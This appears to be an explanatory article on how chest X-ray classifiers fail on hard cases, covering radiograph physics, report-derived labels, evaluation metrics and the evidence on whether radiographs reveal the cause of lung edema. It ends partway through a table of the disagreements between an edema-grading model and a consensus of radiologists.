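# How chest X-ray models fail on hard cases: the cause of lung edema, artifacts that look like disease, and hidden shortcuts

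## What a chest X-ray model does and what is claimed about its failures

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat image made by passing X-rays through a patient's chest onto a detector. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) calls it the most common medical imaging study in the world. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung, and to check that tubes and pacemaker wires are in the right place. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks, programs that learn from labeled examples, to read these images. The networks do well on average, and in some tests they have beaten individual radiologists, but they go wrong on particular kinds of cases.

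### How the image is made

The X-ray tube stands on one side of the patient and the detector on the other. The body absorbs or scatters part of the beam, and the detector records the rest. NIBIB's *Fact Sheet X Rays June 2022* (2022), a primer from a US government research institute, calls the result the "shadows" of the objects inside the body. Bone and fluid-filled lung stop many X-rays and appear white. Air stops few and appears dark, and soft tissue falls in between, as the review *Lung Imaging in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* explains.

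The physics fits in one line. A beam that enters a material with intensity I₀ and crosses a thickness x leaves with intensity

I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, is high for bone, lower for soft tissue and lowest for air. Teaching material from the Open University covers this case of a single material. A real beam crosses skin, muscle, perhaps a rib, lung, perhaps the heart, and then more muscle and skin, so the exponents add up: μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + μ₃x₃ and so on. Each pixel holds only that total. Nobody can work back from one pixel to the separate layers, or to their order. A little dense material can give the same gray as a lot of light material, and fluid behind the lung can give the same gray as fluid inside it.

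Radiologists resolve much of this using shapes, edges and their knowledge of anatomy, but overlapping structures still hide findings from them fairly often. Studies cited in *Soft Tissue/Bone Decomposition of Conventional Chest Radiographs Using Nonparametric Image Priors* found that radiologists could miss about 30% of lung nodules (small round spots, some of them cancers), and that ribs or collarbones partly covered 82% to 95% of the missed ones. Opacities, areas of lung that look whiter than they should, are also ambiguous because water, pus, blood and collapsed lung all whiten the image. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) warns that quite different heart and lung diseases can look identical in intensive care patients.

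### Standing, sitting and lying down

The preferred image is the PA (posteroanterior) projection, in which the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand get an AP (anteroposterior) image instead, in which the beam enters from the front, often while they sit up or lie in bed. The change of position alters the image in ways that look like disease.

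The heart looks larger in an AP image than in a PA image. King's College London's *Radiographic views* says this happens because the beam spreads out from the tube, and the heart, which lies toward the front of the chest, is farther from the detector in the AP image. If the tube and the heart are at distances D and d from the detector, the heart's shadow is D/(D − d) times its actual size. Khan and colleagues give 72 inches as the ideal D and 40 inches as the more usual one at the bedside. If d were, for illustration, 3 inches in the PA image and 7 inches in the AP image, the same heart would look 4% too wide with the patient standing (72/69) and 21% too wide at the bedside (40/33).

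Lying flat (the supine position) also sends more blood to the tops of the lungs, which radiologists accept as normal on a supine image but would call abnormal on a standing PA one. Loose air rises to the front of the chest and loose fluid sinks to the back, so a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) is harder to see, and fluid around the lung is hard to tell from an opacity within it. According to Radiopaedia's *Chest x ray*, patients having AP images are also more likely to be rotated, skin folds appear more often, and the shoulder blades often cover part of the lungs.

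How deeply a patient breathes in also affects the image. Khan and colleagues show two radiographs of one patient, taken a few minutes apart. The center of the chest looks widened and the lung bases look cloudy in the image taken on a shallow breath, but the image taken on a deep breath looks entirely normal.

### From pixels to a yes or no

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical chest X-ray classifier. It takes in a radiograph and outputs a score for each of 14 possible observations, including edema (fluid in the lungs), pneumothorax and "no finding".

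An X-ray image must be shrunk before it goes into the model. A hospital radiograph measures about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *ChestX-ray8*). Irvin and colleagues used images of 320 by 320, which have nearly sixty times fewer pixels. Shrinking can erase small nodules and the fine lines that some lung diseases produce, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. Dataset makers often adjust the brightness as well. Johnson and colleagues rescaled every image to values from 0 to 255, then spread the values out so that each level occurred about equally often, which raises the contrast.

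The pixels then pass through a convolutional neural network called DenseNet121. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the output of earlier layers and records how strongly each patch matches. Early filters tend to respond to edges and spots, and later ones to larger arrangements of them. Programmers do not choose these features. For each of 14 findings, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The scores are separate, so one image can score high for several findings. If a patient has both a front and a side view, the classifier keeps the higher score for each finding.

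Training sets the numbers in the filters and the weights. For a single finding with label y (1 for present, 0 for absent) and score p, the penalty is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, the penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. After every batch of 16 images, the training program adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. The formula contains no term for anatomy or for where in the image the evidence should lie, so any pattern that correlates with the label will lower the penalty, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

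To turn the score into a decision, somebody must pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which the program reports the finding. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

### Where the labels come from

A network of this kind needs labels for a hundred thousand images or more, and paying radiologists to label them would cost too much. Dataset makers instead use software to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care. They used this method for the training labels of CheXpert (224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital), MIMIC-CXR (377,110 images from a Boston hospital), and ChestX-ray8, a US National Institutes of Health collection that later grew into ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images).

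The CheXpert labeler first searches the report's closing summary for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The software checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", because otherwise it would count "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. Finally, it combines the mentions, so that one positive mention makes the label positive and a finding that the radiologist never mentioned stays blank. The edema label covers fluid in the lungs from any cause.

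Errors can enter the labels at two points. One is when the software misreads the report. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two datasets, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. They disputed the labels on 70 CheXpert images, and in 64 cases the original report supported the radiologist over the label. The sample is small and gives rare findings as much weight as common ones, so it does not measure the error rate of a whole dataset. Agreement was still poor, especially for pneumothorax, where it was between 20% and 40%.

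Even when a report is read perfectly, it may not match the image. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared one radiologist's labels for 500 report summaries with the majority view of five radiologists who had only the images. For edema, 49 cases were positive in the report and negative on the image. Part of the reason is that the reporting radiologist knew the patient's history and had earlier films. "Decreased pulmonary edema" is a sensible description of a recovering patient, even if someone shown only today's image would not call it edema. A network trained on that label learns to predict edema from whatever features the image does contain.

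Language models now do some of this labeling, and they handle negations and odd phrasing more flexibly than hand-written rules do. The labels still come from the report rather than the image. *Med-AR* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to extract extra findings from reports and describes the output as weak supervision, because nobody had checked it against the images. It also compared seven language models and found that some over-reported artifacts in particular. The *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) used a sounder procedure, in which a language model proposed labels and three chest radiologists then checked each set against the radiograph without seeing the report. This takes a lot of expert time, so it suits a test set better than a training set.

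### How to score a model

Suppose a hospital runs a pneumothorax model on 1,000 radiographs, with these invented results:

| | Model reports pneumothorax | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a pneumothorax, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%.

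All three figures change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on one. It is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy case, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

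On 500 test studies, the CheXpert model scored at least 0.9 by this measure for edema and 0.97 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It outperformed each of three radiologists on both findings, but not their majority vote. Neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or earlier images. Irvin and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The correct answers were the majority view of five other radiologists looking at the same images, so the test could not detect a mistake that most radiologists would also make.

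A model that scores well at one hospital may not score well at another, either. Rafferty and Rajan trained a similar network on CheXpert, fixed its thresholds there and ran it on MIMIC-CXR. Averaged over six findings, sensitivity rose from 71% to 93%, but specificity fell from 72% to 24%, meaning the network wrongly flagged most images without the finding.

### The claim about hidden failures

Researchers use a few terms to describe how such a model fails. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. For example, doctors treat many pneumothoraces by putting a chest drain, a plastic tube, through the chest wall, so a network can lower its penalty by detecting the tube. A mimic looks like the finding but is an artifact, a normal structure or another disease. A skin fold can produce a line much like the edge of a collapsed lung, though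 Khan and colleagues note that the line of a skin fold continues outside the chest. An edge case is rare, borderline or confounded (mixed up with something else that affects the image), and a model that does well on average may do badly on it. For example, if 20 of the 90 false alarms in the table were skin folds, and the model had been wrong about every skin fold in the data, its specificity would still be 90%.

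In the introduction to *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) claim that a model might identify edema correctly in many patients yet fail catastrophically on cases "that a radiologist would easily catch". They give two examples. One is telling cardiogenic edema, in which high pressure in the lungs' blood vessels pushes fluid out (usually because of heart failure), from non-cardiogenic edema, which has other causes, such as damaged vessel walls that leak. The other is recognizing that apparent infiltrates (an older word for hazy opacities) are artifacts of how the patient was positioned. They write that without explanations that clinicians can recognize, "these failures remain hidden until they cause harm."

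They offer this as motivation for their method, which breaks a classifier's internal activity into patterns that people can inspect. They cite no study for it, and none of their experiments tests either example. Their labels came from the CheXpert labeler, which does not record the cause of edema, so their experiments could not show whether a model confuses one cause with another. They classed 500 of their 5,000 patterns as "artifact", but they did not test whether a patient's position ever produced a false infiltrate. They had planned, but not yet done, a review of the explanations by radiologists on 100 cases.

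They give only one performance figure for the underlying classifier, an average accuracy of 0.88 over five findings. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, overstates how well a model detects findings when most of the correct answers are "no". Based on the label frequencies that Johnson and colleagues report for MIMIC-CXR, a program that always answered "no" would average about 0.85 on the same five findings, if every finding not labeled positive is counted as absent.

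The claim could still be true, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The claim also combines three claims, some of which could be true and others false.

Testing the claim that radiologists easily catch these cases requires a reference standard that does not depend on reading the radiograph. For edema, doctors can measure the pressure in the lung's vessels with a catheter, which Khan and colleagues say can help separate cardiac from noncardiac causes. If radiologists who see only the image often get the cause wrong, a model's failure to name it may reflect a limit of the radiograph.

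Testing whether models miss these hard cases requires images with a known cause of edema or a known artifact. Explaining any failures also requires a way to separate the possible reasons. The image may not contain the needed information, the training labels may not have recorded it, or the network may have learned a shortcut.

The case for interpretability is strongest for hidden failures, the ones nobody has thought to test for. A hospital that collected 200 X-rays with skin folds and counted the false alarms would have found the skin-fold failure without looking inside the model, but someone would first have had to think of testing for them.

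## How far a radiograph can show the cause of lung edema

Tang and colleagues' first example of a case that radiologists would easily catch is distinguishing edema caused by the heart from edema with another cause. This is possible from the image only if the two routes by which fluid enters the lung leave different traces.

### Two ways to flood a lung

Fluid seeps out of the lungs' smallest blood vessels, the capillaries, all the time. It enters the interstitium, the thin tissue around the vessels and airways, and lymphatic channels return most of it to the blood. Ware and Matthay (2005), in *Acute Pulmonary Edema*, describe the flow with the Starling equation:

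Q = K[(Pc − Pi) − (πc − πi)]

Q is the flow of fluid out of the capillary, and K is how easily the wall lets fluid through. Pc and Pi are the fluid pressures inside and outside the capillary. The two π terms are the osmotic pressures inside and outside, which come from dissolved protein pulling on water. Blood pressure pushes fluid out, and the protein in the blood draws it back.

*The alveolar edema equation* (Grotberg, Romanò and Grotberg, 2026) quotes textbook values for a healthy lung. Capillary pressure (Pc) is 7 mmHg and interstitial pressure (Pi) is −8 mmHg, so the pressure pushing fluid out of the capillaries is 15 mmHg. The osmotic pressures are 28 and 14 mmHg, so the pull back in is 14 mmHg. The net outward pressure is 1 mmHg, which a healthy lung can handle.

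In cardiogenic edema, the left side of the heart fails to clear the blood arriving from the lungs, and pressure backs up into the capillaries. If Pc rises from 7 to 25 mmHg and nothing else changes, the net push becomes 19 mmHg. The capillary wall stays intact, so the escaping fluid contains little protein. According to Ware and Matthay, fluid collects in the interstitium when the pressure in the heart's left atrium reaches 18 to 25 mmHg, and above 25 mmHg it breaks through into the alveoli, the lung's air sacs. Fluid overload from kidney failure or too much intravenous fluid can also raise the pressure, even if the heart is healthy. Radiologists often group it with heart failure as "hydrostatic" edema.

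In leakage edema, an injury damages the capillary wall. K rises, and protein escapes along with the water, which weakens the pull that draws water back into the capillary. Mann's *Imaging of Lung Edema* multiplies the protein term in the equation by a reflection coefficient, which is 1 if the wall blocks all protein and 0 if it blocks none. At 0.5, the healthy values above give a net push of 8 mmHg instead of 1, with no rise in blood pressure. Common causes are pneumonia, sepsis (a severe reaction to infection), inhaled stomach contents and major trauma. The severe form of leakage edema is ARDS.

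Both mechanisms can operate in one patient. Grotberg and colleagues also model the second barrier, the lining of the alveoli, and derive the capillary pressure above which the alveoli start to flood:

Pcrit = 0.735 Pair − 0.15 σ + 0.8(πc − πa)

Pair is the air pressure in the alveolus (in cm of water), σ is the surface tension of the liquid that lines it (in dynes per cm), and πa is the osmotic pressure of that liquid. Normal values give a threshold of 19.4 mmHg. For ARDS, Grotberg and colleagues raise the surface tension from 4 to 40 and πa from 0 to 10, and the threshold falls to 6 mmHg, below the normal capillary pressure of about 7.5. An injured lung can therefore flood at a pressure that would not flood a healthy one, and extra intravenous fluid makes it flood faster.

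Treatment depends on the cause. For cardiogenic edema, doctors give diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more water, and drugs that lower the resistance the heart pumps against. They may also need to reopen a blocked coronary artery. For a patient with ARDS on a ventilator, they set the machine to give small breaths (6 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight) and keep the airway pressure below 30 cm of water, which lowers mortality. Girard, Sadana and colleagues (2025), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, also list turning the patient face down and limiting fluids.

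The treatments overlap. *Management of severe acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes the FACTT trial, in which doctors restricted fluids in some ARDS patients, partly with diuretics. This did not change mortality, but these patients spent more days off the ventilator. So giving a diuretic to a patient with leakage edema may do no harm. But a doctor who misses ARDS could leave the ventilator set too high, and one who misses a heart attack could leave an artery blocked.

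### The ten signs and what a bedside image does to them

Milne, Pistolesi and colleagues (1985), in *The radiologic distinction of cardiogenic and noncardiogenic edema*, proposed three principal signs of the cause and seven ancillary ones. The radiology blog roentgenrayreader (2010) reproduces their scheme, which in simplified form is:

| Sign | Heart failure | Fluid overload | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
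| **Principal** | | | |
| Distribution of blood flow | Shifted to upper lungs | Even | Normal |
| Distribution of edema | Lung bases, from heart to chest wall | Central | Peripheral |
| Width of vascular pedicle | Normal if acute, wide if chronic | Wide | Normal or narrow |
| **Ancillary** | | | |
| Blood volume in the lungs | Normal or high | High | Normal or low |
| Peribronchial cuffing | Present | Present | Uncommon |
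| Septal lines | Sometimes | Sometimes | Absent |
| Pleural effusions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rare |
| Air bronchograms | Rare | Rare | Present |
| Lung volume | Reduced | Normal or increased | Normal |
| Heart size | Enlarged | Enlarged | Normal |

In a standing person, gravity makes the vessels at the bottom of the lungs slightly wider than those at the top. Heart failure can reverse this pattern. Mann says the reversal takes years of high pressure in the lung's veins, which thickens some vessels and diverts blood upward, so a first heart attack may not cause it. *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure in Chest Radiogram, Lung Ultrasound and Thoracic Computed Tomography* cites a study in which the reversal had a sensitivity of only 20% and a specificity of 93% for heart failure. The sign is even less useful on a supine image, because lying flat sends blood to the upper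 lungs in anyone.

The distribution of edema depends on the order in which the lung fills. High pressure usually fills the interstitium first and the alveoli later. A damaged wall lets fluid straight into the alveoli wherever the damage is, so the edema is often patchy. According to *Thoracic imaging in the intensive care unit*, Aberle and colleagues (1988) saw a patchy, peripheral pattern in 58% of patients with leakage edema and 13% of those with hydrostatic edema. Mann, however, calls leakage edema typically diffuse and symmetric, and says that the "bat's wing" of central white areas often associated with heart failure is uncommon. When the patient lies flat, fluid and collapsed lung settle toward the back, which a frontal image can't show.

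The vascular pedicle is the bundle of large vessels above the heart. Radiologists measure its width from the point where the superior vena cava, the large vein from the upper body, crosses the right main airway to the point where the left subclavian artery leaves the aorta. The vein is soft and widens as the circulation fills. In *The vascular pedicle of the heart and the vena azygos. Part II*, Pistolesi, Milne and colleagues (1984) found a correlation of 0.80 between pedicle width and total blood volume in 61 heart patients. Pedicle width therefore reflects how full the circulation is, so a patient with leaking capillaries can have a wide pedicle after receiving a lot of fluid. The normal width is about 48 mm in a standing person and about 20% more in someone lying down, and rotating the patient can also change it.

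Three of the ancillary signs come from fluid in the interstitium or just beyond it. Peribronchial cuffing is a thickened ring around an airway, where fluid has filled the surrounding sheath. Septal lines are fine lines, often near the edge of the lung, where fluid has thickened the walls between its small compartments. They usually appear once capillary pressure reaches about 17 mmHg, according to *Cardiogenic Pulmonary Edema in Emergency Medicine*. Pleural effusions form when fluid crosses the lung's surface into the space around it. Mann warns that bedside images often fail to show cuffing and septal lines. Septal lines are also fine enough that they can vanish when an image is shrunk for a neural network. On a supine image, an effusion can look like an opacity in the lung. Milne and colleagues call effusions rare in leakage edema, but Mann lists them as a usual finding.

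Air bronchograms are dark, branching airways that stand out because the alveoli around them have filled. They suggest leakage and are less affected by the patient's position, but pneumonia also produces them.

The other three signs are easy to distort. The lung's vessels look fuller after a lot of intravenous fluid, whatever caused the edema. Lung volume depends on how deeply the patient breathes in, or on the pressure the ventilator applies. The AP projection magnifies the heart, and Ware and Matthay note that heart size can be normal even in cardiogenic edema.

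### How often readers get the cause right

Two observers in the study by Milne and colleagues read 216 radiographs from 119 patients: 61 with heart disease, 30 with kidney failure or too much fluid, and 28 with leakage. They named the correct cause in 86% to 89% of cases. They were most accurate at separating leakage from the other causes (91%) and least accurate at separating chronic heart failure from kidney failure (81%). Only about a quarter of the patients had leakage, so someone who never diagnosed it would have been right about leakage in about 76% of patients. The study also appears to have identified the signs and measured their accuracy on the same films, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

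Two other studies with high scores calculated how well radiographic signs could separate the causes of edema, not how well radiologists diagnosed them. Miniati, one of Milne's co-authors, and colleagues classified 88% of cases correctly using discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of signs that best separates the groups. Smith, Mann and colleagues (1987), in *Radiographic differentiation between different etiologies of pulmonary edema*, scored the films of 94 critically ill patients and calculated that heart size and septal lines "could have been used" to separate cardiogenic from leakage edema in 83% of cases. In both studies, the signs held useful information, but a doctor who didn't already know the best rule might not have extracted it.

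Aberle and colleagues used a stronger reference standard in a study of 45 patients. They determined the cause of the edema from clinical evidence and from samples of the edema fluid, which is high in protein when the capillaries leak. Ware and Matthay report that a composite score of radiographic signs correctly identified 87% of the cardiogenic cases but only 60% of the noncardiogenic cases.

Accuracy was lowest in the study of the sickest patients. Thomason, Ely and colleagues (1998), in *Appraising pulmonary edema using supine chest roentgenograms in ventilated patients*, studied 33 people on ventilators who were lying flat and had catheters in their lung arteries. Three chest radiologists read the films without clinical information, and their mean accuracy was 41%. Nineteen patients had leakage edema, so calling every case leakage would have been right 58% of the time.

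The signs had misled them because 15 of the 19 patients with leakage edema had at least one sign of fluid overload. Heart size and pedicle width correlated with the catheter pressure (r = 0.52 and 0.45), but individually they accounted for only about a quarter and a fifth of its variation. Thomason and colleagues calculated that a rule combining a pedicle wider than 63 mm with a heart wider than 52% of the chest would have raised accuracy to 73%. They chose those cutoffs on the same 33 patients, so accuracy would probably be lower in new patients.

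Much of the gap between 41% and 89% therefore comes from comparing figures for a rule fitted after the fact with figures for a doctor's judgment. Severity and position also matter. Ventilated patients lie flat, often receive a lot of fluid, and may have both kinds of edema at once.

The reference standard can also affect the score. Doctors estimate the pressure behind the edema by wedging a catheter in a branch of the lung artery, and a reading above 18 mmHg points to heart failure or overload. But a patient with sepsis who has received liters of fluid can have a reading above 18 and still have leaking capillaries. Milne and colleagues themselves called catheter measurements "not infrequently inaccurate". Some cases may not have one correct label. *A new view of pulmonary edema and acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Ketai and Godwin, 1998) argues that the two-way split is inadequate, partly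 because very high pressure can tear the capillary wall and make it leak. Mann shows a patient whose artificial heart valve had clotted. The pressure rose so suddenly that the alveoli flooded with hardly any sign of fluid in the interstitium, much as they would in leakage edema.

### What one sign is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change the odds of a diagnosis. For cardiogenic edema, it is the share of cardiogenic cases that show the sign divided by the share of leakage cases that show it. Multiplying the odds of cardiogenic edema before checking for the sign by this ratio gives the odds after finding it.

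Aberle and colleagues found a widened pedicle in 56% of patients with leakage edema. Even if every patient with cardiogenic edema had one too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. If a doctor starts with a 50% probability of cardiogenic edema, the odds are 1 to 1. A wide pedicle would raise them to 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 64%. The true ratio must be lower, because some patients with acute heart failure have a normal pedicle.

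A stricter cutoff can do better. In *Validation of the vascular pedicle width as a diagnostic aid*, Farshidpanah, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested a threshold of 70 mm in 80 intensive care patients. Sensitivity was 55% and specificity was 88%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.12, or about 4.6. If the probability of cardiogenic edema starts at 50%, a pedicle above the threshold raises it to 82%, but a narrower one lowers it only to 34%. The patchy, peripheral pattern favors leakage about as strongly, with a likelihood ratio of 58/13, or about 4.5.

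Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is valid only if the signs are independent within each type of edema, and many are not. High blood volume, for example, can widen both the vascular pedicle and the heart, and Thomason and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the two. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, and doing this with several signs can give near certainty that isn't justified.

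### Doctors often disagree about the same image

If the signs were easy to read, doctors would at least agree with one another. Researchers measure agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect agreement.

Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, showed 12 radiographs to 286 intensive care doctors. Without clinical information, the doctors had to call each film consistent with ARDS, inconsistent or equivocal. They matched an expert panel on 42% of the films, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They agreed with one another 45% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13, which implies that chance alone would produce about 37% agreement.

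The doctors then took a course of at least 90 minutes that went through the same 12 films. Two months later they classified 55% of them correctly, but kappa was still only 0.18. The panel itself considered a third of the films equivocal, which made the test harder than everyday practice. But even among the films the panel considered consistent with ARDS, the doctors had classified only 58% correctly before the course.

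*The Randomized Educational Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Diagnosis Study* (Goddard, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2018) found much the same in a randomized trial of 463 staff on an ARDS study. Those who trained before the test got 58% right, compared with 56% for those who trained afterward, and agreement was about 0.3 in both groups. Experts agreed more in a study cited by Peng and colleagues, in which 21 of them read 28 randomly selected films with a kappa of 0.55. Pierson, in *Can we Agree on the Diagnosis of ARDS?*, reports that the films those experts found hardest included ones with mild opacities, effusions, collapsed lung, poor technique or monitoring equipment lying over the chest, all of which are common in intensive care.

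Some of the disagreement is about whether opacities are present, before anyone considers the cause. In *Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography for the diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Caldonazzo, Herpe and colleagues (2026) compared radiographs with CT scans, which show the lung in slices, in 277 ventilated patients. The study excluded patients with cardiogenic edema, so two intensivists only had to decide whether both lungs had opacities. One had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 54%, the other had 78% and 76%, and the kappa between them was 0.42. When the disease spared the upper lungs, they missed 33% and 46% of cases.

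Agreement was higher in studies that gave doctors the rest of the patient's record. In *Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs* (Sjoding, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), physicians reviewed clinical data while labeling films to train a network. Their agreement was 0.56 on the intraclass correlation, a related measure for graded scores. In *Can we improve the reliability of ARDS diagnosis*, three clinicians reviewed 205 patients and reached a kappa of 0.50 on whether each had ARDS. They still disagreed mainly because they read the images differently. These studies used different doctors and films, so they can't show how much the clinical data helped.

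### What doctors use besides the image

The patient's history often suggests a cause. Chest pain or known valve disease points to the heart, and a recent infection or vomiting while barely conscious points to leakage. Ware and Matthay warn that the history can also mislead. A patient who collapses during a heart attack may inhale vomit and develop leakage edema, and an injured patient may develop fluid overload from treatment.

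Doctors can also measure BNP, a hormone that the heart releases when its walls stretch. Heart failure is unlikely when BNP is below 100 pg/ml and likely when it is above 500, but levels in between are of little help. In very sick patients, even a high level may not mean heart failure. Ware and Matthay cite a report of eight patients with sepsis whose left ventricles worked normally but whose BNP levels were all above 500.

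An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows directly how well the heart pumps and whether its valves work. In one study, its assessment of the left ventricle agreed with the catheter data in 86% of 49 critically ill patients. The scan is weaker at detecting a heart that pumps normally but fills poorly, so a normal result does not rule out cardiogenic edema.

Ultrasound shows wet lung as bright vertical streaks called B lines. *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure*, a meta-analysis that included 78 studies of lung ultrasound, puts its sensitivity for heart failure or congestion at 87% and its specificity at 89%. Telling one kind of edema from the other is a different task, and Grotberg and colleagues state that B lines alone cannot reveal the cause. Other details of the scan can help. *Lung ultrasound and the interstitial syndrome in tuberculosis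 endemic regions* explains that in cardiogenic edema, the B lines tend to be symmetrical and the lung's surface looks thin and regular. In ARDS, normal patches lie beside badly affected ones and the surface is thick and irregular, according to *Combined Approach with Ultrasound and Pressure–Volume Loops to Manage Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*.

The official definition of ARDS also relies on more than the radiograph to establish the cause. *A New Global Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Matthay, Arabi and colleagues, 2024) requires low oxygen, a trigger such as pneumonia or sepsis, and onset within a week of the trigger or of new or worsening symptoms. Imaging must show opacities in both lungs that effusions, collapse or nodules do not fully explain, and the imaging can now be ultrasound as well as a radiograph or CT. Heart failure or fluid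 overload must not be the only or main cause of the edema. The committee acknowledged that doctors often disagree when reading radiographs, but kept them because they are the most common imaging in critically ill patients. If there is no trigger, or the cause is uncertain, *Current Insights into Clinical, Molecular, and Therapeutic Approaches to Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* recommends an objective check of the heart, preferably an echocardiogram. A patient can have ARDS and heart failure together, so a dataset that allows only one cause per image will mislabel some patients.

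*Radiographic issues in adult respiratory distress syndrome*, an older review, holds that experienced observers with good-quality films can usually tell whether edema is caused by leakage, and the results of Milne and colleagues support that. But among the patients Thomason and colleagues studied, three chest radiologists were wrong more often than right. When a model gives the wrong cause from the image alone for a ventilated patient lying flat, it may be making the same mistake a radiologist would.

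## How edema models are trained and where they go wrong

A network learns to match its labels, so it has a reason to learn the cause of edema only if the labels depend on the cause. If the label is "edema" both for a patient with heart failure and for a patient with ARDS, telling the two apart does nothing to lower the training penalty. Researchers have tried several targets:

| Training target | What a high score means | Does the target depend on the cause? |
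|---|---|---|
| "Edema" in the radiology report | A radiologist would probably report edema | No |
| Severity grade | The lungs hold a lot of fluid | No |
| BNP in the blood | The heart's walls are probably stretched | Partly |
| Measured lung water | The lungs hold a lot of fluid | No |
| Physicians' diagnosis, made with the patient's chart | Physicians would probably diagnose ARDS (or heart failure) | Yes |

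### Report labels

A network trained on CheXpert's labels may pick up clues to the cause of edema, because it also learns to report an enlarged heart and pleural effusions. But the labels don't record the cause, so the network isn't taught which combinations of findings go with which cause.

Newer models can name a cause without any such training. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One sample output cites increased markings in the lower lungs and an enlarged heart, and labels the edema cardiogenic. The final answer lists eight findings and matches the reference list exactly. But the reference list includes edema without its cause, so the score would have been the same if the model had attributed the edema to sepsis. An enlarged heart is also weak evidence of a cardiac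 cause in a bedside image.

### Severity grades

Horng, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning to Quantify Pulmonary Edema in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks to grade edema as 0 (none), 1 (vascular congestion, or overfull vessels), 2 (interstitial edema) or 3 (alveolar edema). They started with 247,425 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, but graded only images from emergency visits that ended with a diagnosis of heart failure. A keyword search of the reports produced grades for 3,354 images from 1,266 patients.

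This restriction made sense because their keywords included "interstitial opacities" and "alveolar infiltrates", which might mean pneumonia in another patient, but edema is the likelier explanation in someone with heart failure. However, it also meant that the networks were given no graded examples of leakage edema in patients without heart failure.

One of their two networks started as an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. This let it learn from about 220,000 ungraded radiographs, including those of patients without heart failure. The other network had first learned to recognize everyday photographs. Horng and colleagues tested both on 141 images from 123 other heart-failure patients. Three senior radiology residents graded these images, and an attending radiologist joined them when they disagreed. The AUROCs were:

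| Comparison | Autoencoder network | Photograph-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Alveolar edema vs. none | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Interstitial edema vs. none | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Vascular congestion vs. none | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Alveolar vs. interstitial edema | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Interstitial edema vs. vascular congestion | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The networks could usually distinguish alveolar edema from no edema, but were much worse at separating adjacent grades. The test set contained only 16 images of alveolar edema and 20 of interstitial edema, so the figures are imprecise. In a larger test against the report-based grades, the AUROCs for distinguishing interstitial edema from congestion were even lower, at 0.59 and 0.63.

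The residents' first grades did not fully match the final consensus either. Their agreement with it was 0.72 to 0.83 on a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, compared with 0.70 for the autoencoder network and 0.41 for the other network. This comparison favors the residents because they helped form the consensus.

Horng and colleagues then looked at every image on which a network and the consensus disagreed, and assigned a reason:

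| Reason for the disagreement | Autoencoder network | Photograph-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Edema between two grades | 38 | 38 |
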